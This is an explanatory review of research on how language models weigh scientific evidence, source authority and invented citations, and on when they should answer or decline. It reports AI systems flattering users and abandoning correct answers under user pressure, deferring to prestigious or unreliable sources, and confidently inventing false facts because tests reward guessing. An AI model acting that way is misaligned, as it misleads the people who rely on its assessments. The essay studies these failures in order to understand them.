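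Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a drug might give it a 50% chance of working, just as they would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Their credence about the drug is much less stable, because a single good trial could move it to 5% or 95%.

Under the guidance, authors should also grade a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. The results about cliques, for example, depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

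### A third verdict

Many automatic fact-checkers can answer only "supported" or "refuted". That works for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" but not for a claim that a drug is effective when six trials were positive and five were negative. Either answer would hide the trials that contradict it. These fact-checkers may also label a claim "refuted" just because they found no evidence for it.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows a third verdict, "uncertain", alongside "support" and "refute". "Uncertain" applies when a system has found relevant evidence but the evidence is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting, including when equally credible sources disagree. "Support" requires evidence that directly backs the claim. "Refute" applies when the evidence contradicts the claim or when a thorough search finds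 nothing to back it. Ai and colleagues justify the second use of "refute" by placing the burden of proof on the claim, and they stress that a verdict on this basis doesn't mean the claim is false.

The broad definition of "refute" works for bixonimania, because a real disease would have left hospital records, but it works much less well for a new, untested claim. Few readers will take "refuted" to mean "nobody has studied this yet", so a system that uses these verdicts should at least tell readers which of the two situations it found.

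Ai and colleagues collected 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain in molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. For each claim, a system has to search the scientific literature and match the experts' verdict on whether it is true. One true claim is that TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B. Some false claims describe planets that astronomers announced and later ruled out.

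Claude Sonnet 4.6 often disagreed with experts even when it had abstracts to read. On 406 of the biology claims, it matched the experts 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that experts had chosen, and 52.2% of the time when it read five abstracts from a search. In both cases it answered "refute" too often, because it treated missing support as a reason to reject the claim.

Ai and colleagues built ProClaim, a system that searches in rounds. After each search, it records relevant facts, the paper each came from and whether each counts for or against the claim. A small separate program then judges whether the record is sufficient or the search should continue. ProClaim matched the experts on 73% of all claims, compared with 68% each for Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents with the same search tools. The record itself seems to help. On a sample of 200 claims, Sonnet matched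 the experts 77% of the time using ProClaim's extracted facts, 70% using the full text of the same papers where available, and 65% using their abstracts.

The table gives the share of the 85 claims about nuclear states on which each system was right, uncertain or wrong, to show what the third verdict changes. FIRE is a fact-checking system and OpenScholar answers questions from scientific papers.

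| System | Right | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProClaim | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| Claude Code | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| FIRE | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| OpenScholar | 2% | 98% | about 0% |

ProClaim and Claude Code made about the same share of errors, so ProClaim's advantage came from reaching a verdict more often. FIRE was wrong on about 68 of the 85 claims. Only 8 of the claims are false, so it must have labelled at least 60 true claims as refuted. OpenScholar made almost no errors, yet it ranks below FIRE on the study's main score, the share of right answers.

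Every claim in the test has a settled answer, so "uncertain" never counts as correct. The test measures how often a system fails to recognise a settled finding, but not whether it says "uncertain" about unsettled ones. The astronomers' database also lists candidate planets that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out, and these would make good test cases.

### Do models know how much a result should count?

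A system can give a probability that a claim is true, rather than a verdict, and revise it as results come in. In October 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* with 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology. A typical hypothesis says that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, such as the same drug in other cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. It does not see the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly, whose result serves as the correct answer.

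Igoe and colleagues scored the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − θ)²,

where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the direct experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Half of the hypotheses are true, so a program that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and lower is better.

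GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did no better than that program because they underestimated how often hypotheses turned out to be true. They could still tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752 respectively.

The design of the test may partly explain this. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data are significant, so a low starting probability would be sensible for a randomly chosen hypothesis, but the researchers had balanced the set so that half the hypotheses were true. However, telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

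The test also has no separate label for inconclusive results. In the drug data, θ is 0 both when the gene clearly responded in the opposite direction and when the result was too weak to show anything. A model that gives a low probability may therefore be predicting an inconclusive experiment rather than predicting that the drug has no effect.

Igoe and colleagues also measured how much each new result changed a model's odds that a hypothesis was true. They divided the odds after the result by the odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the model implicitly assigned to the result, and compared this with how often such hypotheses proved true. Every model overreacted, and Qwen3-30B did so most when it answered without reasoning. Its changes were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale, so when it multiplied the odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about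 1.35. The order of the results also affected the models, although the same results should lead to the same conclusion in any order.

The models also differed from biologists on which results were most relevant. All of them gave too little weight to drugs that work by the same mechanism as the drug in the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to a summary of a drug's effects across the whole genome than to measurements of the gene in question. This is the problem of indirectness in GRADE, where a result covers a great deal but has little bearing on the claim.

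Training helped considerably. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B to minimise the Brier score or a similar measure. The best reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, and another version made changes of nearly the right size. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept its calibration but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in each area were true. A model can apparently learn how confident to be in general, but it needs knowledge of the field to recognise which results matter.

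### Source rank against evidence quality

GRADE's criteria don't include how famous the person reporting a result is. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) used twelve health claims to test how source and evidence affect four models (GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B). Some claims were clearly false, such as that the flavouring MSG immediately destroys brain cells. Others exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely, such as that walking more than 7,500 steps a day brings "zero" additional benefit.

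Each model rated a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and wrote a statement contradicting its own view. It then saw that statement with a source and a description of evidence, and rated the original claim again. The source was an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology or the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence was a pilot study of 24 people, a survey of 380, a ten-year study of 12,400 or a multi-site randomised trial of 8,200, which three laboratories had replicated. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of source and evidence.

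The results do not show whether rank or evidence weighed more. Qi and Lerman's main score is

change in rating / (source rank × evidence quality),

with rank and quality each numbered from 1 to 4. If a model moves two points for the Reddit user with the pilot study, the score is 2. If it moves the same two points for the WHO with the large trial, the score is 2/16, or about 0.13. Dividing by the product assumes in advance how strong each combination is, so the score can't reveal which part had more influence.

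The division also makes the models look harder to mislead than they were. Qi and Lerman call all four models immune to the clearly false claims because the models' average scores were close to zero. But they report in the appendix that the models moved one to two points towards agreeing with those claims when the WHO was the source.

A second measure, which comes closer to an answer, counts how often a high-ranking source moved the model further than a low-ranking one when the evidence was of the two weakest kinds. Averaged over the twelve claims, this happened in 75% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 46% for Qwen, 40% for Grok and 34% for Llama. Rank therefore often added weight to poor evidence in GPT-4o, and less consistently in the others. There is no matching figure for how often better evidence moved a model further when the source stayed the same, which would be needed to compare the effects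 of rank and evidence quality.

It is rational to give the source some weight. An anonymous user who describes a trial of 8,200 people may have invented it, while the WHO probably hasn't. The source matters less when the evidence is an uncontrolled pilot study of 24 people, because such a study would prove little even if the WHO described it accurately.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a score that avoids the division problem. A model reads conflicting numerical estimates from several sources and gives its own, and the score is

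(ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the estimate from the source under test and c is the average of the others. If the others average 40, the source says 60 and the model answers 45, the score is 0.25. Researchers can change the source or the evidence and see how the score moves, without deciding beforehand how much either should count.

### Does fuller evidence protect a model's judgement?

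A model may grade evidence correctly until a user objects. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose authors rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, had to match these ratings.

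The models saw the claim alone or with up to three passages from the assessment: a description of the evidence, a list of research gaps, and the authors' explanation of their confidence. In some versions, the user also pushed for a rating at the far end of the scale by stating it as their own view, questioning the correct rating, or saying that several researchers disagreed with the correct rating. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings when the user said that researchers disagreed. Each column after the first adds one passage.

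| Model | Claim only | + evidence | + research gaps | + confidence explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

Fuller evidence protected the models only partly. The description of the evidence helped Mistral and Qwen a great deal but made Gemma and Llama more likely to give in to the user. Adding the research gaps made Gemma and Llama worse still. Koneru and colleagues suggest that presenting uncertainties on their own makes it easier for a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour.

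All four models did best with the authors' explanation of their confidence, but that passage usually contains the answer, such as "high confidence", which a model only has to repeat. Even so, Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, got only 66.5% right under the same pressure. The authors rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a program that always answered "high" would have beaten Gemma and Llama and come close to Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B.

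This also explains how a model can look robust without understanding the claims. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% on the claims alone, both with and without the user's objection. That is almost exactly the share of claims rated "high", so the model may have answered "high" nearly every time.

The user's messages ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following an instruction rather than changing their assessment. The rating would still mislead anyone who relied on it, but developers would need to fix the problem by teaching the model that a user's instructions can't change how strong the evidence is, rather than by adding more evidence to the prompt.

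### Which features reveal weak evidence?

Sample size is easy to find in a text and helps determine the margin of error. If half the patients in a study recover, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way with 24 patients and about 1 point with 8,200. But a large sample reduces only chance error. A system that ranked studies by size would put Qi and Lerman's ten-year study above their randomised trial, which had fewer participants. Under GRADE, the trial would start at high certainty and the ten-year study at low, because participants in the ten-year study were grouped by their own habits rather than at random.

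Replication is valuable when the studies are independent, so a system should count separate experiments rather than articles. It should also record studies that contradict the claim, as ProClaim does, because searching only for supporting studies will make almost any claim look well replicated.

Dates matter because later work can overturn a finding. A system that reads an article announcing a new planet needs to search for later work about that planet before it calls the discovery settled. An old result that nobody has challenged may still be sound, so age alone is a poor reason to reject it.

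The mere presence of a list of limitations is almost no indication of how strong the evidence is. The National Climate Assessment, for example, describes research gaps for every key message, including those in which its authors have very high confidence. A system needs to judge whether a particular gap affects the claim, because marking down every admission of uncertainty would favour authors who admit none. If scientists don't know exactly how fast a glacier will melt, that weakens a forecast of its size in 2050 but not the claim that it is shrinking.

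The source's rank, the user's insistence, the amount of text and an empty search result are all weaker guides to whether a finding is settled, though each influenced some of the models in these experiments.

Even the useful features are only descriptions, which anyone can write. A system that graded the fake bixonimania trial from the trial's own description would start at high certainty and perhaps take off one level for the small sample. It would then rate the evidence about an invented disease as moderate certainty. To avoid this, the system would have to establish that the trial took place before grading it.

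## Can distrust of a source make a system reject a true claim?

If a system discovers that the bixonimania trial never took place, it should stop counting the trial as evidence, but it should not conclude from the forgery alone that the disease doesn't exist. Although that conclusion is correct, the same reasoning would make the system reject a true claim that someone had supported with a fake reference.

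Rejecting a claim only because one distrusts its source is a form of the genetic fallacy. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* defines this as judging an idea by its past instead of its present merits, unless the past is relevant to those merits. A summary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* gives the example that a fool saying it is sunny is no reason to think it is dark.

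### Returning to the starting odds

Suppose a reader gives a claim a credence of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. An article supporting the claim has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 28 to 3, a credence of about 0.90. The reader then learns that the article doesn't exist. Its likelihood ratio is now 1, so the odds should return to 7 to 3. If the reader instead treats the fake article as evidence against the claim and divides the starting odds by 4, the odds fall to 7 to 12, a credence of about 0.37, and the reader disbelieves the claim without having found anything wrong with it.

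The exception is a source whose choice of claims is evidence about whether they are true. If a website publishes 10% of the true health stories it receives and 40% of the false ones, because false ones attract more readers, a story's appearance there has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4, and 0.37 is the right answer.

An invented citation can be evidence against the claim it is meant to support, since an author who had a real study would normally cite it. The strength of this evidence depends on why the citation was invented. A person who fabricates a reference may have looked for a real one and failed. A language model may invent a reference for a well-known fact just because someone asked for references, which gives little reason to doubt the fact.

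Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog*, tested whether models respond correctly to a source's stated accuracy. Their prompts described a predictor that picks the right option out of four with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The likelihood ratio for the option it picks is

r / [(1 − r) / 3] = 3r / (1 − r).

At r = 25% this is 1, so the prediction should have no effect. Below 25%, the prediction counts against the option, because the source is wrong more often than someone guessing at random would be.

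Two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, were influenced too much by unreliable sources. On average, they moved towards a predictor's choice even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds on that choice by 361, but it typically multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models also moved slightly towards an answer from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

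Models can also make the opposite error. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B wins because B has priority. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B should still win because B has the highest score.

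Every model got the original question right. After the withdrawal, the models' average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Letting them reason briefly raised the second figure to 74.5%. In some of the remaining errors, the models treated the candidate who had lost priority as disqualified and compared only the other two. They may also have treated the withdrawal as a sign that the user wanted a different answer.

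The pattern was similar in two sets of logic problems, but in a set of short stories about people and objects, the models did slightly better when the answer should have stayed the same. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised the rate at which they kept correct answers by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Training on a task helped much more, but the benefit carried over only weakly to other tasks.

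Models may also discount a source with a good record because of how the source explains that record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an informant had the same twenty-week forecasting record whether they attributed their forecasts to a measuring post or a river spirit. Every model tested gave less weight to the reliable informant's claims about natural causes when the informant attributed the forecasts to the spirit. That is reasonable for claims unlike the forecasts, since someone who misunderstands why a method works may misapply it. But it would be a mistake to discount next week's forecast for the same reason, because the record is better evidence of its accuracy than the explanation is.

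### AuthorityBench: true claims with invented citations

AuthorityBench, from *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), is the largest test of how citations affect a model's judgement of true claims. It contains 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true. Each claim appears with a real citation and with an invented one, which makes 220,564 prompts. Each also appears without a citation for comparison. The citations give an author, a venue and a year, in 40 sentence patterns.

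Khurana and colleagues tested seven models, four of them on a sample of 15,000 prompts. They gave another model, Qwen3-8B, information on whether each claim was true and used it to judge whether each response was a "hallucination", meaning an error. The table shows the errors on true claims with an invented citation, how much they rose compared with no citation, and whether invented citations led to more or fewer errors on false claims.

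| Model | Errors on true claims | Rise (points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

The rise of 3 to 22 points appears in every model. In Khurana and colleagues' own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation (42.2% and 19.4%) than on true claims with an invented citation. This contradicts their statement that true claims with an invented citation were the worst condition for every model.

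They describe the result as a failure "under authority pressure". But a citation for a true claim points towards the right answer, so a model that simply deferred to citations should have made fewer errors on true claims. Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as if the citation had made them suspicious. Claude's errors rose by 15.0 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 on false ones, so with equal numbers of each, the overall rise was about 4 points. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim, so suspicion alone doesn't explain their results.

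The prestige of the journal made almost no difference. Across four levels of prestige, error rates differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points, with no steady trend in any model. This would make sense if the models had recognised the citations as fake, because an invented article in *Nature* is no better evidence than one in an obscure journal. The result is also further evidence against deference, which should have been stronger for more prestigious journals.

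### Did the models reject the claim or the citation?

The sentence "According to Smith et al. (2015), Lima is the capital of Peru" is false if Smith and colleagues never wrote such a paper, even though Lima is the capital of Peru. A model that replies "This is incorrect, because no such paper exists" reasonably objects to the citation. But a judge that is given only the fact that the claim about Lima is true, and must answer yes or no, may count the reply as an error.

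Two people also labelled 1,500 of the responses, and the reported agreement was 90.7%. This is evidence that the labels are consistent, but a yes-or-no label can't distinguish rejecting the citation from denying the claim.

Some other results fit this explanation. Sentences that began "According to" a source were the riskiest or second-riskiest format in five of the seven models, while sentences that gave only an author and a year were the safest in six. "According to" makes the source part of what the sentence asserts, whereas an author and year barely mention it.

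The real citations don't provide a reliable comparison either. They raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points in GPT 5.4 mini, compared with 19.6 points for invented ones. But the general-knowledge claims had no academic sources, so Khurana and colleagues attached details of real papers from other fields. A real medical paper cited for a fact about a pop group is still a false citation, and a careful model should object to it. Invented citations were also most harmful on general-knowledge claims, with error rates on true claims of up to 77.9%.

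Mismatched citations also raised DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims, from 7.0% with a citation from law to 35.7% with a citation from another field. But Claude responded almost identically to matching and mismatched citations, so a mismatch can't be the full explanation.

AuthorityBench therefore shows that citations disrupt models' answers about true claims, but it does not measure how often a model comes to disbelieve a fact. A better test would have models judge separately whether the claim is true and whether the citation supports it. A deployed system can also separate these questions by removing a citation it has found to be fake and judging the claim again without it.

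The choice of verdicts also matters. In *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about the news (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), fact-checkers label a claim "false" only when evidence clearly contradicts it and label ambiguous claims "true". This keeps true claims from being rejected for lack of support. ProClaim instead refutes a claim when a search finds no evidence, which protects readers from unsupported claims. Each rule hides a kind of uncertainty that a third verdict would show.

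### Measuring both kinds of change

Many tests of flattery measure only how often a user talks a model out of a right answer, so a model that never changes its answer can get a perfect score.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. A user then gives wrong advice on those 700 questions and good evidence for the correct answer on the other 300. The stubborn model changes nothing and finishes with 700 right. The flexible model gives up 10% of its right answers and corrects 80% of its wrong ones, so it finishes with

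700 − 70 + 240 = 870.

A test that counted only the lost answers would put the stubborn model first, with 0% against 10%.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two rates separately. The yielding rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons when a user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" The updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading a note with supporting evidence. They also presented the same note as the user's opinion, starting with "I think". The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

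| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The last two columns contain the same evidence, but all four models corrected fewer errors when it seemed to come from the user. It makes sense for a model to give less weight to the user's word when the user offers only an opinion, but it makes less sense when the model can check the reasoning in a note, as in the arithmetic questions, where Gemma's updating rate fell from 75.9% to 51.9%.

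Training models not to yield often made them update less. On one set of fact-checking questions, it lowered Llama-3.1's yielding rate by 32.9 points and its updating rate by about 50. In three of the models, the training reduced yielding on all four sets of questions, but on three of those sets it also lowered at least one of the updating rates. It did not reduce yielding in Qwen3, which had yielded least before training. Training models both to resist yielding and to update worked better, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

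One reason may be that the same parts of a model drive both changes. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most strongly associated with each behaviour on one question set, and 32 to 45 of them were the same. Gupta and colleagues similarly found shared attention heads for different misleading cues.

Every note supported the correct answer, so a model that believed any reference note would have an updating rate of 100%. A complete test also needs notes with false evidence, to check that a model reads the evidence and doesn't just respond to the words "reference note".

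In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models answer a question, see six simulated peers agree on an answer, and answer again. The peers' messages were of the same kind whether their answer was right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B came close to the stubborn model in the example. It abandoned only 18.4% of its right answers when the peers were wrong, but corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers when they were right. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% and corrected 98.2%. Gemma did far better on the first measure and Qwen on the second, but neither was good at telling right advice from wrong.

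Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. Compared with a divided group, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes of answer by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial ones by 18.8. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong answers, so the right answer already had the most support. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder.

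Methods that make a model more steadfast need the same two-sided test, and so does criticism from models. Asking the models to reflect before finalising their answers made them less willing to change at all, and Ni found that showing a model its earlier answer protected right answers but also blocked corrections. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, six models reviewed statistical claims and criticised every one, including the valid ones, so the presence of criticism was no evidence that a claim was flawed (a likelihood ratio of 1). The details of the criticism were more useful, because the models named the specific flaw in at least 76% of the flawed claims.

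### False balance and manufactured doubt

A writer can also undermine a true claim by presenting a settled question as open. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines this practice, false balance, as treating opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side. Writers often do this because they want to be fair.

In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate a climate change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" Read refused because he thought the question was as settled as whether smoking causes cancer. The programme went ahead with another guest.

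Such a debate can mislead even a sensible listener. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* explains why with the example of a newspaper report on a painting. One art historian says it is by a famous artist and another says it isn't. The report doesn't mention that the first historian used a method nearly all art historians reject. Readers who know only that two experts disagree have good reason to suspend judgement, so the fault lies in the report rather than in their reasoning.

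The likelihood ratios give the same result. When two equally reliable experts disagree, their ratios cancel out and the audience's odds stay the same. A debate with one guest from each side doesn't show how many other experts agree with each guest.

Journalists may present both sides without judging between them because they have no time to check who is right, but sometimes the facts are already available. Hughes and colleagues (2023), whom the same article cites, studied the BBC's coverage of a 2019 Conservative promise to build 40 new hospitals. The BBC's own fact-checkers had concluded that 40 new hospitals were not being built, but the main television news simply put the Conservative leader's claim beside the Labour leader's rebuttal.

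Manufactured doubt is a deliberate attempt to make a settled question look open. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting research and experts that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They didn't need to prove that smoking was safe, because people who thought scientists still disagreed had less reason to quit. A system that counts articles or experts on each side is an easy target for this tactic. A system that treats a bad source as evidence of falsehood is also vulnerable, since anyone could discredit a true claim by publishing bad arguments for it.

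In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether a doubting user would push three small open models into false balance on climate change, vaccines and evolution. Cheon scored 135,000 single responses, mainly by counting phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two equal sides. On climate change, none of the models retreated from the consensus. Llama-3.1-8B used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one, and no more two-sided phrases.

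Phrase counts are a crude measure, but a separate judge also found Llama's reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But on vaccine myths, Llama's rebuttals were slightly weaker when the user was sceptical.

Another weakness appeared in longer conversations. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama's average score for asserting the consensus fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points while its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50. Cheon's prompts included sceptical users but no contrary documents, so the results don't show what a model does when a search returns one page from each side.

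### Where should even-handedness end?

In 2016 the reporter Christiane Amanpour urged journalists to aim for truth over neutrality and criticised coverage that gave climate change deniers equal time. Mutsvairo (2016), in *Why journalistic balance is failing the public*, replied that truth is surely a matter of perspective. That is a fair point about which climate policy is best, but not about whether the planet is warming.

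Standards for AI answers increasingly make this distinction. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) judges neutrality differently for factual questions and questions about what people should do, and treats presenting weak and strong evidence as equal as a fault. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that questions which depend on contested values have no single objective answer, but that an answer can still represent only the significant positions.

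The number of people who hold a view is a reasonable guide to whether it is significant enough to include in an answer about values. For a factual question, the guide should be the evidence, because many people can believe something false. An answer can still mention that a false belief is common without suggesting that it may be true.

Complaints of bias, whether from one side or both, are a poor guide to how fair an answer is. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side.

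Many questions mix facts and values. Whether a city should ban petrol cars, for example, depends on how much pollution they cause, what a ban would cost, and how people weigh clean air against convenience. A good answer can state the health effects firmly, give a range for the cost, and set out the main views on the trade-off. Separating these parts keeps the writer from obscuring the facts as mere opinion or presenting personal values as evidence.

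A harder objection is that someone has to decide which facts are settled, and experts can be wrong. The rule in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the neutrality of two encyclopedias, is that articles should cover significant viewpoints proportionately and not state "seriously contested assertions" as facts. Manufactured doubt makes a claim look seriously contested, so applying this rule well depends on judging who is contesting the claim and with what evidence.

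The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example of how writers can allow for expert error without false balance. In September 2026, a writer could have accurately said that many results assumed the hypothesis but nobody had proved it. That statement would have told readers more than presenting a debate between one believer and one sceptic, and it would not have been a mistake even though the hypothesis was refuted a month later.

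## When should a system answer, and when should it decline?

A model with weak evidence for an answer can give it anyway, search for more evidence, state the odds, ask what the user meant, or say that it doesn't know. The best choice depends on why the model is uncertain and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Why the system is uncertain

A model that never learned the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, is missing a fact that some people know. It should look the date up and, if the search fails, say so. The result of tomorrow's coin toss can't be looked up because the toss hasn't happened yet. "A 50% chance of heads" is therefore a complete answer, and a model that declined to give it would withhold something useful.

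*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives an example of an ambiguous question. A user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The model may have plenty of information about both, so searching for more or stating a probability would not help. It should ask which the user meant, or cover both if that takes only a sentence.

Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from chance in the world aleatoric. Uncertainty can change from one kind to the other. For example, the result of a coin toss is a matter of chance before the toss, but once the coin has landed under a cup, anyone can learn the result by lifting the cup. A more practical test for a system is whether any source it can reach would change its credence.

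One question can combine all these problems. If someone asks "Is Saturday's match still on?", the system may need to ask which match, check whether the club has already cancelled it, and give the odds that rain will stop it.

Other questions are clear but lack essential information, such as asking how long a train takes to travel 300 kilometres without giving its speed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) argues that a model should decline these questions and say what is missing. The paper describes a small model, trained with rewards for doing both, that handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1.

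### How training and tests reward guessing

Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain them in two steps.

The first step concerns the initial training on text. Any model that writes statements can also judge them, because one can check whether it gives a statement a high or a low probability. Imagine testing this on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

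error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − small corrections.

The corrections are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities match its training text. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore write false ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share to estimate that about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text would be ones the model had never seen. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state such birthdays about as often as people do, but it has to invent them. The researchers therefore expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

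This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up questions in a fixed database, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human text poorly. The rule also doesn't explain invented references very well. People usually mention a publication in several places, so references should rarely appear only once, yet models often invent them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

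The second step concerns later training, which doesn't remove the problem because developers compare versions of a model by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

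### The threshold rule

A test can remove this incentive by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when the model's confidence, c, is greater than t and negative when c is less than t, so answering is worthwhile only in the first case.

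With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here by mistake.) A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so it should decline. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. If a search would raise its chance of being right from 60% to 95%, the expected score becomes 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8, and searching is better than declining as long as it costs less than 0.8 points.

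The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer and lose 0.6 points on average.

The right confidence threshold t depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. They propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer where errors do more harm.

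### How far does scoring explain guessing?

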